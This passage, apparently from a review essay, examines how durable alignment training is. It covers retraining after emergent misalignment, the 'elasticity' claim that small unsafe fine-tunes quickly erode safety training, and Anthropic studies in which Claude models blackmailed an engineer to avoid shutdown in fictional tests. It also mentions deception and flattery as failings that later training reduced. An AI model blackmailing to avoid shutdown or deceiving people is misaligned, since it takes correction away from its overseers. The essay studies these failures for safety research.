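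Retraining worked much better than editing in the experiments at OpenAI. Wang and colleagues retrained the GPT-4o model that had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code, using secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent. Retraining on good health advice, which had nothing to do with code, reduced them to 0.5 percent.

Retraining reversed the damage less completely than these figures suggest. After longer retraining, some kinds of bad behaviour had still not fully returned to their original levels, and the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on a different subject mainly stops the bad behaviour from spreading and does less to undo the original lesson. Even so, a disposition can survive edits to its known directions and still be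 suppressed by a small amount of ordinary training, so robustness to one kind of removal is weak evidence of robustness to another.

### Drift back towards earlier behaviour

GPT-4o recovered quickly, but good values can be reversed just as easily, so its recovery does not show that they are durable. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, which uses much more text than later stages.

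Their argument treats a model as a program for compressing data, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, its compression of the older datasets gets worse. Ji and colleagues derive that the loss for each is roughly inversely proportional to its size:

|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂,

where |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment datasets and the Δs are the losses. If pretraining used a thousand times as much data, the model loses what it learned from alignment a thousand times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

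The derivation makes strong assumptions. It treats the model as if it learned from all the datasets together, but developers train on them one after another. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, and Ji and colleagues call this assumption the theory's main weakness.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their safety fell faster after a few unsafe examples, and they ended up less safe than the others. After the initial fall, further unsafe training had less effect. Among models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the initial fall was steeper in larger models. It was also steeper in models with more pretraining.

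Unsafe training examples teach unsafe answers directly, so a steep fall after training on them doesn't prove that the model is returning to its pretraining behaviour. Training on neutral text would test this better. A second experiment compared how easily models moved backwards and forwards between stages of training, by training the model from each stage on answers from the other. Moving backwards gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, but some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two errors were also measured on different texts, so the answers from the earlier stage may just have been easier to predict.

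If elasticity is real, models tend to return to whichever behaviour they were trained on more. That could explain why a few good examples restored GPT-4o's earlier behaviour, since the 6,000 insecure answers were a small addition to its previous training. It would also mean safety training is easy to undo when it is small compared with pretraining on other behaviour. Adding several mechanisms for a value would not help much if continued training weakened all of them at once.

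### How far good values spread

Fine-tuning a model on bad car maintenance advice can make it recommend crimes. Evidence from Anthropic suggests that how broadly a model generalizes from good training data depends on what the data contains.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, while the tests gave the model tools and let it act alone. Kutasov and colleagues think that in such unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters, many of them from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation and suggests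 that some of its good behaviour was tied to the character called Claude.

They then tried several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved across three tests.

| Training examples | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, with good actions | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with good actions and ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
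| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The training in the first row used about 10,000 examples in which the model never took the bad option, but helped only a little. Examples that also explained the reasons worked far better. Training on advice to users was the most efficient, although in those conversations the user faced the dilemma and Claude only had to respond. It also led to better results on a separate, broader audit than training on examples modelled on the tests. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why), the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

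The inference account offers a possible explanation. Someone who declines to blackmail an engineer may be honest or just cautious, so the action alone reveals little about their character. Their reasons reveal more, and a model that revises its representation of the character can apply it in other situations. Bad advice reveals character even without stated reasons, because few careful people would give it. Nobody has tested whether the same internal structure is involved in both cases.

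Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories did not feature situations like those in the tests. But the model did not fully adopt what it learned as its own, since it gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what it believes itself. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same gap. If a value is attached to a character, anything that makes the model stop playing that character could disable the value, however many components express it.

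Seven months later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) was less hopeful on behalf of another team at Anthropic. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the finding by Kutasov and colleagues that the most obvious kind of training hardly generalised, but it suggests that their better methods have not solved the problem.

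In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more success with ten specific failings, including deception and flattery. They had AI agents devise training methods and test them on public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already know how to measure these failings, and good results on them don't show how a model will behave in situations nobody has thought to test.

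It is also unclear how long such improvements last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning, but this training also rewarded harmless behaviour, which pushed in the same direction. Anthropic says that the work with automated researchers did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training most likely to reveal a drift back to earlier behaviour.
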